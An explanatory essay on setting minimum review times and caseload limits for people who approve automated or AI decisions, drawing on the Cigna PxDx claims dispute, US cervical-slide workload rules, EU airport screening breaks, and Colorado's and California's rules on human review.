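# Setting review times and caseload limits for people who check AI outputs

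## What a review time and a caseload limit are meant to do

Many organisations let software propose a decision and ask a person to approve it before it takes effect. A bank may do this with loan applications, a social media platform with posts that its filters have flagged, and a health insurer with claims. The reviewer is meant to catch the software's mistakes, but can only do so with enough time to look at each case. Two kinds of rule are meant to protect that time. A minimum review time is the shortest time a reviewer must spend on a case before the system accepts a decision. A caseload limit is the largest number of cases one reviewer may decide in a day or shift.

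A dispute over the American health insurer Cigna shows why people ask for such rules and how hard it can be to establish how long a review took.

### The Cigna dispute

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by Patrick Rucker and colleagues. It examined PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), a system that Cigna uses to check bills after treatment. Software checks whether the diagnosis is one for which Cigna considers the billed procedure medically necessary. Cigna pays if it is, and otherwise the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signs the denial. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials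 at a time in about ten seconds.

ProPublica attributes the 1.2-second average to internal company documents and does not explain how it was calculated. Cigna may have timed single cases, or someone may have divided the length of a session by the size of a batch, and it is unclear whether time spent reading before the click counted. The average can be roughly checked against an internal spreadsheet, which listed 121,000 PxDx cases for one medical director in January and February 2022, more than 80,000 for another and more than 63,000 for a third. If the busiest of these doctors had worked eight hours on each of the roughly 40 working days in those months and done nothing else, each claim would have received about 9.5 seconds. At 1.2 seconds each, the same claims would have taken about 40 hours, or an hour per working day. The exact average is therefore uncertain, but these doctors could not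 have spent minutes on each claim if the spreadsheet counts denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica it does. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

Cigna answered the general charge by calling the reporting "biased and incomplete", and in July Cigna (2023) issued a public rebuttal. On a web page about the process, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. The company says it applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and pays 94% of the claims automatically. It also says nobody loses care, because the review happens after treatment. In its formal reply to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

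Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed that May, but gave no figure of their own. They said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims, which is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' account.

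In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California. They said their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors used the tool, PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument on March 31 in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that the plan's wording rules out a process in which software decides and a doctor merely "pushes the button". He let two claims go ahead, one for breach of Cigna's duty to run the plans in their members' interest and one under California's unfair competition law. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients lacked standing to bring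 the two surviving claims because they had no evidence against Cigna's statement that PxDx never handled their bills.

The ruling is narrower than the phrase about the button suggests. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) points out that a judge at this stage decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim. The judge's reasoning about the medical director is based on the plan's wording, and he did not say how many seconds would have been enough.

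Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported on October 30 that the patients had asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna have until January 11, 2027 to oppose the request and the patients have until March 15 to reply. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. No court has yet decided how long Cigna's doctors spent on a claim.

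### A floor and a ceiling

The medical director's signature is an example of a decision gate, a point at which an AI output cannot take effect until a person has approved, changed or rejected it. PxDx requires a doctor's signature only for denials. The software pays matching claims automatically.

Whether a system is called "AI" matters little for setting review times, though Cigna would object to the term here. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn from data in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Elizabeth Edwards, a lawyer at the National Health Law Program, says in Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) that very simple rule-based programs do much of the harm in insurance. Someone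 signing off a list of mismatched codes needs time to find out whether the machine is wrong, as does someone signing off the output of a large neural network.

A minimum review time sets how long a reviewer must spend on each case, at the least, and a caseload limit caps the total number of cases they review. Software can enforce both by keeping the approve button inactive until the minimum time has passed and by not assigning more cases once the reviewer reaches the limit.

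Neither rule is enough on its own. If a reviewer has 420 minutes a day for casework, a two-minute minimum allows at most 210 cases, but an employer can make 210 the daily target, so that hard cases get the same two minutes as easy ones. A limit of 70 cases allows an average of six minutes each, but a reviewer can still rush through all 70 in 15 minutes. With both rules, the reviewer can't approve a case at a glance and can save time on easy cases for hard ones.

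Even a short minimum review time would have changed PxDx greatly. At 30 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 would have taken 25 minutes. The 121,000 claims listed under the busiest doctor would have taken about 1,000 hours, roughly three times the working hours in two months.

### The capacity condition

That last sum is an instance of a general constraint. Cases multiplied by minutes per case cannot exceed the minutes that reviewers have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on keeping human review within its capacity, writes it as

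V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time that one output needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L is larger than C, some outputs go unreviewed or each one gets a thinner review. Naito presents the condition as an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and L is indeed hard to pin down, because somebody has to decide what a proper review consists of. Once L has a value, though, the rest is arithmetic.

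Suppose a careful review takes six minutes and one reviewer has 420 minutes a day. The organisation then adopts an AI system that triples the number of cases, and it hires nobody. 5% of the outputs contain an error, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors with enough time and 50% without it. The two catch rates are invented for the example.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 70 | 210 |
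| Minutes needed at six per case | 420 | 1,260 |
| Minutes available | 420 | 420 |
| Minutes per case if every case goes through | 6 | 2 |
| Errors in the queue | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Errors caught | 2.8 | 5.25 |
| Errors missed | 0.7 | 5.25 |

The reviewer now catches nearly twice as many errors as before, which will look like an improvement in a monthly report. But the number of errors that get through has risen more than sevenfold, and nobody has a count of those. Naito argues more generally that institutions respond to the errors they observe, while the errors they miss increase unnoticed.

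Neither a floor nor a ceiling adds any time to C. If the organisation in the example imposes a six-minute floor, the reviewer finishes 70 cases a day and the other 140 wait. After a five-day week the backlog is 700 cases, or ten working days of review. The floor makes the shortage visible to managers and customers as a queue, instead of hiding it in two-minute reviews that look like six-minute reviews from the outside. The organisation then has to hire more reviewers, send fewer cases to the gate, or accept the delay.

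Hiring more reviewers may not help for long where outsiders control how much is submitted. Naito writes about fields such as patent applications and court filings, where anyone may submit and AI makes submitting easy. If the load in such a field grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once delays the shortage by only 2.6 years.

An insurer, by contrast, chooses much of its own review volume. In 2014, ProPublica reports, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, after paying every claim for the test without review. Company officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna went ahead. Those denials would take nearly 3,000 hours of doctors' time a year at an assumed ten minutes each, compared with about six hours at 1.2 seconds each.

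The expected saving is about $135 per denied claim, but former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars. With a full review, many of these denials would have cost more than they saved. Muney made the same point about cheap claims in general, and added that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Besides slowing reviewers down, a minimum review time can therefore make some automated decisions not worth taking at all, which a patient may welcome but an employer paying for the health plan may not.

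### Automation bias and the override rate

A reviewer with plenty of time may still accept a machine's output out of habit, without checking it enough. This tendency is called automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both beginners and experienced radiologists.

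Reviewers tend to defer to the software for several reasons. Its suggestion frames the question before the reviewer has formed a view. A reviewer may feel unqualified to contradict a system that handles specialised data, or may fear the consequences of rejecting a recommendation that later proves correct. People also check less when errors are rare, and Naito notes that they then miss a disproportionate share of the few that occur. The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signed it. These reasons for deferring are separate from a lack of time, but a reviewer who is short of time has little chance to resist them.

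The most obvious way to look for automation bias is to measure the override rate, which is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. A low rate can mean either that the model makes few errors or that reviewers miss most of them. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches every error, the override rate is 2%. If the model is wrong in 20% of cases and the reviewer catches one error in ten, the override rate is still 2%, but the reviewer approves 18 wrong outputs in every hundred. Both examples assume that the reviewer never overturns a correct output. Reviewers do that too, which makes the rate even harder to interpret. An organisation can distinguish the two cases if it knows the model's true error rate or the share of errors the reviewer catches, which it can measure, for example, by deliberately placing known mistakes in the queue.

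Complaints from the people affected are a poor substitute. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to cover his $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. In May 2023 ProPublica reported that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which serve mainly older Americans, appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those refusals went through a different process from PxDx. The 80% figure is also not an error rate for all refusals, because people who appealed probably had stronger cases than those who didn't.

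### Four views on setting the limits

People who accept that reviewers need time still disagree about how to secure it. Supporters of fixed numbers want a rule to state a minimum review time and a maximum caseload, so that an inspector can check both against a log. Supporters of an open standard would require "sufficient" time and let the amount depend on the circumstances, much as existing legal duties of human review do. Others would set limits for each domain by timing careful reviews and testing how many errors reviewers catch at different speeds. Sceptics doubt that such limits protect anyone, since a reviewer can wait out the required time without reading the output.

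## The case for fixed numbers, and why one number cannot serve every task

The two sides in the Cigna lawsuit can argue about what counts as a doctor's decision partly because no rule says how long the doctor must spend on a claim. If a regulation had required at least 30 seconds, an inspector would have needed only an honest system log to check compliance. Supporters of fixed numbers see this ease of checking as the main advantage. If the rule instead requires "sufficient" time, somebody has to decide afterwards how much would have been enough, and the employer usually knows far more about the cases than the inspector does.

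A fixed number also helps against pressure from employers. A company that gives its reviewers six minutes per case pays three times as much for review as a competitor that gives them two, and a rule that binds both companies removes the competitor's advantage. A manager with a backlog can ask a reviewer to speed up, and if the reviewer answers that the cases need more care, the manager can treat that as a difference of opinion. A reviewer who has reached a legal maximum can refuse without defending their pace, at least where somebody enforces the rule and protects people who invoke it.

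Two existing rules show how fixed limits work in practice. The United States limits how many cervical smears a person may screen in a day, and the EU limits how long a person at an airport may look at X-ray images without a pause.

### The American limit on cervical slides

In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a clinician collects cells from the cervix and a laboratory prepares them on a glass slide. A trained screener, called a cytotechnologist, then searches the slide under a microscope for abnormal cells. Most slides are normal, and nobody rechecks most of the slides that the screener passes. Reviewing AI outputs is similar in that errors are rare and a missed one can do great harm.

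In November 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the Wall Street Journal reported that American laboratories were missing cervical cancers because overworked screeners rushed through their slides. Some laboratories paid by the slide, so a screener who looked less carefully earned more. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize in 1988. That year Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which required the government to set a maximum number of slides that one person may screen in 24 hours.

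The resulting regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, sets the maximum at 100 slides and requires the screener to spread them over at least eight hours. *Informatics applied to cytology*, a review of software use in the field, gives the limit as 12.5 slides an hour, or 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine at most 50. The limit covers a screener's work at all laboratories combined. Laboratories must record each screener's slides and hours.

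Under the regulation, the 100-slide maximum also "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". Without that clause, a laboratory could turn the ceiling into a quota, as the employer with the 210-case target did in the earlier example. A laboratory can still hint that it prefers fast screeners, but it can't openly demand 100 slides a day from everyone.

Most screeners should have a personal limit below the national maximum. A supervisor must set each person's limit according to their performance and reassess it at least every six months. A screener who misses abnormal cells at 90 slides a day should therefore get a limit well below 90.

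States can set stricter limits. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York's public health laboratory, gives a limit of 80 cervical slides over no less than eight hours in proposed revisions to the state's laboratory standards. The limit applies to both pathologists and cytotechnologists who examine slides that nobody has evaluated before. New York stopped requiring cytotechnologists to register with its health department in December 2024, but the Wadsworth Center says they must still meet the workload standard.

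In 2024 inspectors cited two laboratories for failing to set, reassess and document individual limits properly, and for having no adequate procedure for reducing the limit on shorter shifts. They could establish this from policies, records and interviews, without judging whether any particular slide had received enough attention.

### Counting the machine's share of the work

When the government set the 100-slide limit, a person searched the whole slide. Machines now do part of the search. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* describes how the ThinPrep imaging system selects the 22 areas of a slide that most need attention. The screener looks at those areas and examines the entire slide only if they contain abnormal cells. A competing system, FocalPoint GS, selects 10 areas. With both systems, a person checks a machine's output, and the time needed depends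 on what the machine has found.

At first, regulators set a separate daily limit for each machine. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed up to 200 slides a day when it approved the first of these devices in 2003. Five years later, it allowed up to 170 for FocalPoint GS. The 200-slide limit included slides that the screener then examined in full, and it stayed the same no matter how many of them there were.

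The current method of counting corrects this. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, gives the weights. A slide counts as half if the screener looks only at the selected fields, as one if the screener examines it in full by hand, and as one and a half if the screener does both. The weighted total may not exceed 100. If a share *p* of the machine-screened slides needs a full examination after the selected fields, each slide counts on average as 0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 1.5 × *p*, which simplifies to 0.5 + *p*. The largest permitted number of slides is therefore

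N = 100 / (0.5 + *p*)

If no slide needs a full examination, N is 200, the FDA's original ceiling. If one slide in five needs one, N falls to 142, and if half do, it falls to 100. The original ceiling was therefore consistent with the newer weights only on a day when the screener had no reason to look beyond the machine's selection on any slide.

The professionally recommended limit has since fallen below the legal one. The American Society of Cytopathology, in recommendations reproduced by CAP Today, advises that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day by the same weighted count. It also counts breaks as part of the shift, so a four-hour shift with two 15-minute breaks leaves three and a half hours for screening. An eight-hour shift on that pattern leaves seven hours, or six minutes per slide at 70 slides, compared with 4.8 minutes at the legal maximum.

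A number in a regulation can also remain in force after the way of working it was written for has changed. In a comment to a federal advisory committee, the American Society for Cytotechnology (ASCT, 2012) pointed out that the 100-slide rule predates automated screening and much of the other technology screeners now use. It asked for enough flexibility to accommodate new technology.

That request has become more pressing. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes a newer system, recently cleared by the FDA, that photographs the slide and shows the reviewer a gallery of relevant cells. We can't assume that looking through such a gallery takes half as long as searching a slide. *Cervical cancer screening aided by artificial intelligence, China* reports an average diagnostic time of 1.5 minutes per sample at one large laboratory, less than a third of what the American limit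 implies. This shows how far the working pace with a new machine can differ from the figure in the rule. It doesn't show that 1.5 minutes is enough, because a laboratory can be fast by missing things.

### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) limits how long airport screeners review images without a break, but not the number of cases or the time per case. People who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch. They must then stop reviewing for at least 10 minutes, though they may do other work at the checkpoint. The requirement applies only when images arrive in an uninterrupted flow. The regulation also lets software clear some images without human review, so fewer images reach screeners. Two recent amendments, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU)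 2025/920* (2025) and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), did not change the 20-minute limit.

The origin of the limit is uncertain. The doctoral thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) traces it to laboratory research on the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they spend on a monitoring task. Its only source for this is a conversation with an airport security expert, so the explanation is a plausible guess. Participants in that research typically watched a screen for a simple signal, whereas baggage screeners search cluttered images and must make a decision about each one.

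*Why stop after 20 min?* (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020) tested the 20-minute limit in a laboratory. For an hour, 71 professional screeners inspected baggage images, with one group taking a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other working straight through. Detection did not get worse over the hour in either group. The breaks made no difference to performance, although screeners who went without them reported more distress. However, threats are much rarer at a real checkpoint than in the test, where they appeared in one image in eight in the less demanding version and one in two in the other.

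Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues then followed 41 screeners at a working airport for four months, during which the screeners inspected more than 436,000 images (*Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, 2023). Twenty-two screeners could work for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired, while 19 kept to the usual 20 minutes. All worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. To measure detection, the airport's software inserted pictures of fictional weapons and other prohibited items into images of real bags. These are seeded errors, known mistakes placed in the queue as a test.

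The long-session group caught 85.5% of the fictional items and the control group 85.7%. The long sessions averaged only about 35 minutes, so the similar rates offer limited reassurance about hour-long sessions. The comparison could also have missed a gap of a few percentage points, because there were few screeners and large differences between them.

Buser and colleagues found that detection in the long-session group stayed stable over time when images arrived at a low or average pace. At a high pace, which accounted for about 15% of images, screeners gradually worked faster and caught fewer of the items. Screeners said that continuing became difficult after about 39 minutes on average. The researchers suggest that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes could be feasible if other airports get similar results.

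The regulation's limit is therefore probably stricter than many screeners need on a quiet day, though it may still be useful at a high pace. The field study also found that differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, pace, time of day and the progress of the study combined. This favours the American approach of setting personal limits below a common ceiling, which the airport rule doesn't do.

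*Time on Task Effects During Interactive Visual Search*, by Godwin, Liversedge and colleagues, describes how airports are replacing flat X-ray images with three-dimensional scans that screeners can rotate and enlarge. A session length that suits one kind of image may not suit the other.

### One rule for three tasks

Each precedent covers one narrow task in which cases take roughly the same time, and the rule for slides still needs adjustments for the reviewer and the machine. Neither sets a minimum time per case. The airport in the field study instead gave screeners at most 20 seconds to decide about each bag, and they took less than four seconds on average.

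Suppose a legislature required everyone who checks AI outputs to spend at least 60 seconds on each case and to check at most 100 cases a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, 100 cases would leave an average of 4.8 minutes each, the same as under the rule for slides.

This rule would be unworkable at an airport. The screeners who kept to the 20-minute limit checked about 123 images per session on average, so they would have used up their daily allowance before their first break. The 60-second minimum would have made each image take about sixteen times as long.

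The table applies the same rule to three tasks: confirming that an obvious spam post is spam, checking a loan application against a score, and sentencing an offender with the help of a risk assessment. The review times are assumptions chosen to show the difference in scale.

| Task | Assumed time for a proper review | Cases that fit into eight hours | Cases the rule allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious spam post | 5 seconds | 5,760 | 100 |
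| Loan file | 20 minutes | 24 | 100 |
| Sentencing | 3 hours | 2.7 | 100 |

For spam, the rule wastes nearly all of the time it requires. Reviewing 10,000 spam posts a day takes about 14 hours, which two people can cover. Under the rule, a platform would need 100 people, each of whom would reach the daily limit after an hour and 40 minutes. The platform would more likely stop sending these posts to a person. That may be sensible for obvious spam, but it would remove the human check that the rule was meant to protect.

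Loan files have the reverse problem. A lender could comply with the rule by giving each reviewer 100 files a day. Under the capacity condition, 100 files at 20 minutes each require 2,000 minutes, but the reviewer has 480, about a quarter of that. A reviewer could also finish all 100 in 100 minutes, since the illustrative rule, unlike the rule for slides, does not require the work to be spread over at least eight hours.

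The rule would give almost no protection in sentencing. Its minimum is one minute for a decision about somebody's liberty, and even the 4.8-minute average is less than 3% of the assumed three hours. No judge would sentence 100 people in a day because a rule about AI permitted it, but a court administrator defending a crowded list could correctly point out that it was far below the legal maximum. An employer or institution can cite a limit that is much too loose against a reviewer who asks for more time.

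Choosing a different number doesn't solve the problem. With a minimum of 20 minutes, the loan file would get the time it needs, but each spam post would take 240 times as long as necessary and the sentence would get only a ninth of the three hours it needs. The longest assumed time is more than 2,000 times the shortest, so any number in between is badly wrong for at least one of those two tasks.

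Supporters of fixed numbers can accept that one number cannot serve every task and ask for a separate number for each, as the two precedents do. Somebody then has to measure the case weight, which is the average number of minutes a given type of case takes when reviewed properly, and revise it when the software changes. The numbers would still be fixed in the sense that an inspector could look them up.

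### Waiting out the timer

Even a well-chosen minimum review time can't make a reviewer read. Someone can open a case, look at their phone for 60 seconds and approve it as soon as the button becomes active. If the system allows several open cases at once, they can open 50 in separate windows, wait a minute and approve them all. Sceptics add that the timer may make matters worse, because the log will show a full minute of review for each case, so an approval given without reading will look like a careful one.

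Software can stop reviewers from running the clock in 50 windows at once by timing only one case at a time. It can't do much about a reviewer who looks at a phone while the clock runs. A system could require the reviewer to scroll to the end of the file or tick a box, but people soon learn to do this without reading the file.

A minimum review time makes bulk approval slow and visible, even if it can't make anyone pay attention. Even the 30-second minimum considered earlier would have stretched the Cigna doctor's ten-second batch of 50 denials to 25 minutes, if the clock ran for one case at a time. An employer who has to pay for that time has much less to gain from a review that nobody carries out. The reviewer also has less reason to skip the file, since skipping it no longer gets the work done sooner. This argument doesn't depend on whether people think better when they are made to wait,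 a question psychologists have tested.

When reviews have a minimum time, the log can also give an inspector a reason to look further. If a reviewer closes nearly every case between 60 and 63 seconds, whether the file has two pages or forty, they are probably waiting for the button to become available. The pattern isn't proof, because a quick reviewer with a run of easy cases would produce something similar. To find out, the organisation would have to test whether the reviewer catches errors, which can take a long time. Buser found that an airport needs to show each screener about 100 images of fictional weapons to get a reasonably reliable score. A reviewer with 100 cases a day, 2% of them seeded errors, would need 50 working days to see that many, whereas the log would show 50 approvals in ten seconds on the day they happened.

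## The case for an open standard of sufficient time

Lawmakers who regulate automated decisions have mostly required a competent person to consider the machine's output properly, and left the organisation to work out how long that takes.

One reason for an open standard is that a general law has to cover many kinds of decisions. Colorado's new law on automated decisions applies to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). To set a separate minimum time for each type of decision, the legislature would have to measure case weights in all these fields and keep them up to date.

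Lawmakers also worry that employers will treat a fixed minimum as all they have to do. If the law requires 60 seconds, an employer that allows 61 has complied, even for a forty-page file. Under an open standard, the employer would have to explain why a minute was enough. Supporters of fixed numbers distrust employers' greater knowledge of the cases, but supporters of an open standard think that knowledge is why employers should have to justify the time they allow.

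### Oversight without minutes in Europe

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that builds a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

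Neither article mentions review time or caseload. "Support" could include enough time, and it is hard to see how someone with four seconds per case could interpret an output. But a company could also argue that a manual and a helpline count as support. The only number in Article 14 is a minimum of two people, who must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

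The Act does offer an indirect way to set a review time. The builder's instructions must describe the human oversight measures, and the user must follow those instructions. A builder who had timed careful reviews could therefore state how long one takes, and a bank or employer that ignored the figure would struggle to defend itself. But builders have little commercial reason to do this, because a product that needs ten minutes of staff time per case is harder to sell than one that seems to need none.

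These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The EU has postponed them to December 2027.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. When such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the person affected can contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The AI audit toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, lists manageable caseloads for reviewers but gives no figure. An employer that overloads its reviewers therefore risks criticism from an auditor, and decisions it regards as human may legally count as automated.

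### Colorado's presumption

Colorado has gone further by treating the reviewer's time as evidence. Its Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which the governor signed on May 14, 2026, replaced a 2024 law that never took effect. The new Act applies only if a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. This is hard to establish when a person saw the tool's score and also read the file, and even that person may not know how much the score mattered.

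On November 19 the state attorney general's Department of Law adopted rules that address this difficulty with a presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the main passages. If a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the company reviews that output before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision. The company can rebut the presumption, but it has to produce the evidence.

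In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding. The manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, but a manager who simply hires the first name on a ranked list can't.

According to Staney, several kinds of evidence count towards a rebuttal:

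- The decision-maker independently analysed substantial information other than the tool's output.
- They "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so.
- They had the authority and the expertise to carry out their own review.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

The standard refers to the time needed to study the other information, so a minute spent looking at the score would not count, however accurately the software recorded it. This avoids part of the problem with timers, because an employer has to connect the minutes to something the reviewer read or did.

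Suppose a recruiter has six hours to review 120 applicants ranked by software, and properly reviewing an application and a work sample takes 15 minutes. If the recruiter spends the six hours carefully reading the top 24, the employer has good evidence about those applicants. The ranking is why nobody independently reviewed the other 96. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that an output can also count as a material influence if the employer used it to filter or narrow the information it considered. To have equally good evidence about all 120 applicants, the employer would have to pay for 30 hours of reading.

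An employer may decide not to give its recruiter enough time. The presumption only determines whether the Act applies to the decision, and an employer that accepts that it does can still leave its recruiter with six hours or with one. It must then notify applicants, explain rejections and offer a human review to those who ask for one. If one rejected applicant in twenty asks, the same share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal, and each review takes half an hour, the employer spends about three hours on reviews. Reading all the applications properly at the start would have taken 24 hours more than the recruiter had. Colorado therefore gives employers a reason to allow the first reviewer enough time but doesn't require it, and many employers will find it cheaper to comply with the Act's other duties.

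### Does the presumption punish agreement?

The department published a first draft in August and a second in October. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the presumption in the October draft applied only if the output was also consistent with the decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this condition confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who studies the evidence and reaches the same conclusion as a good tool falls under the presumption simply because both were right. Companies would then have less reason to pay for human review.

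The objection has some merit, but agreement, like a low override rate, can come from an accurate reviewer or from one who approves everything. The employer should have to show what the reviewer did because it holds the records. A rebuttal should also be easiest when the reviewer did study the evidence.

The Chamber asked the department to remove the condition and instead build the rule around the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work. Neither Staney nor Barnes & Thornburg mentions the condition in describing the adopted rules. If the department did remove it, the presumption is now wider because it also covers a reviewer who disagreed with the tool. That reviewer can still use the disagreement as evidence.

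This last kind of evidence could lead an employer that wants a record of independence to encourage reviewers to overturn a few outputs, whether or not those outputs are wrong. That would raise the override rate and make the decisions worse. Evidence of time and independent reading is harder to manufacture, though an employer can exaggerate it.

California takes almost the opposite approach in rules that also apply from January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), an article for privacy professionals, explains that the rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if the company's reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test sets no explicit time requirement, although analysing a file takes time. Colorado has no general exception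 for decisions that a human reviews, according to *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner. A California employer therefore has more to gain than a Colorado employer from describing a hurried glance as an analysis.

### Human review on request

When the Colorado Act applies to a decision, a person who receives an unfavourable outcome can ask for a second review, by a human. The company must send an explanation of the tool's role within 30 days of the decision and answer a request for more information within 15 days. If the person asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

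These deadlines limit how long the person waits but don't guarantee the reviewer any time. A company could leave a request untouched for 44 days and decide it in a minute. When many requests arrive together, the deadline even reduces the time available for each review. A reviewer with 420 minutes a day has about 13,400 minutes in 45 calendar days, which include about 32 working days. That allows about 45 minutes per request if 300 people ask for a review on the same day, but only four and a half if 3,000 do, unless the company finds more reviewers.

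The company can't hand the work to another scoring tool. Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in the review, but the ban is probably narrower than that. The October draft applied it to automated decision-making technology, a legal category that excludes tools used only to summarise, organise or translate information for a person. Mondaq notes that such tools could still help. If the adopted rules keep this distinction, a reviewer may read a machine's summary of a file but may not consult a second machine's assessment of the applicant. The summary saves time but can leave out a detail that would have changed the decision.

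How much time a second review needs depends heavily on what the person is contesting. The first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* gives two examples. In one, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its tool counted violations of the rental agreement. An investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them, but the tool did not have that information. The reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence and consider whether it changes the outcome. In the other, a shopper applies for a store credit card at the till and the tool rejects the application. The reviewer checks that the tool worked properly, finds that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without studying the underlying evidence.

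The card review might take two minutes and the lease review an hour. Both fall under the same draft rule, so the department would have struggled to choose a number of minutes. But an open standard can allow reviews that miss errors. The check on the store card, for example, would not reveal that the credit score itself was wrong unless the shopper raised it.

The August draft also set conditions that protect the reviewer's judgement more than their time. Where feasible, the reviewer could not be the person who made the first decision or anyone who worked under them. The draft barred management from steering the outcome and required the company to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The company also had to keep a record of each review, including timestamps, the evidence available and a written justification.

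People have a right to a second review, but a company must provide one only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The National Law Review (2026) reports that the relevant factors under the adopted rules include the possible harm to the person, the cost of the review, its technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses must support its position with specific evidence. The more time a proper review takes, the more it costs, and the stronger the company's argument for not providing it. The drafts addressed this problem in the gravest cases by presuming that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need, such as housing.

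### The limits on enforcement

No one has yet tested any of this in a real dispute, and a court order currently prevents the state from starting one. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's earlier AI law, the 2024 act, partly on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case in support of xAI. On April 27 a federal magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, suspended enforcement at the request of both xAI and the attorney general, as Colorado Politics reported in *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The order gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction after the state adopts final rules under the 2024 act or any replacement, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

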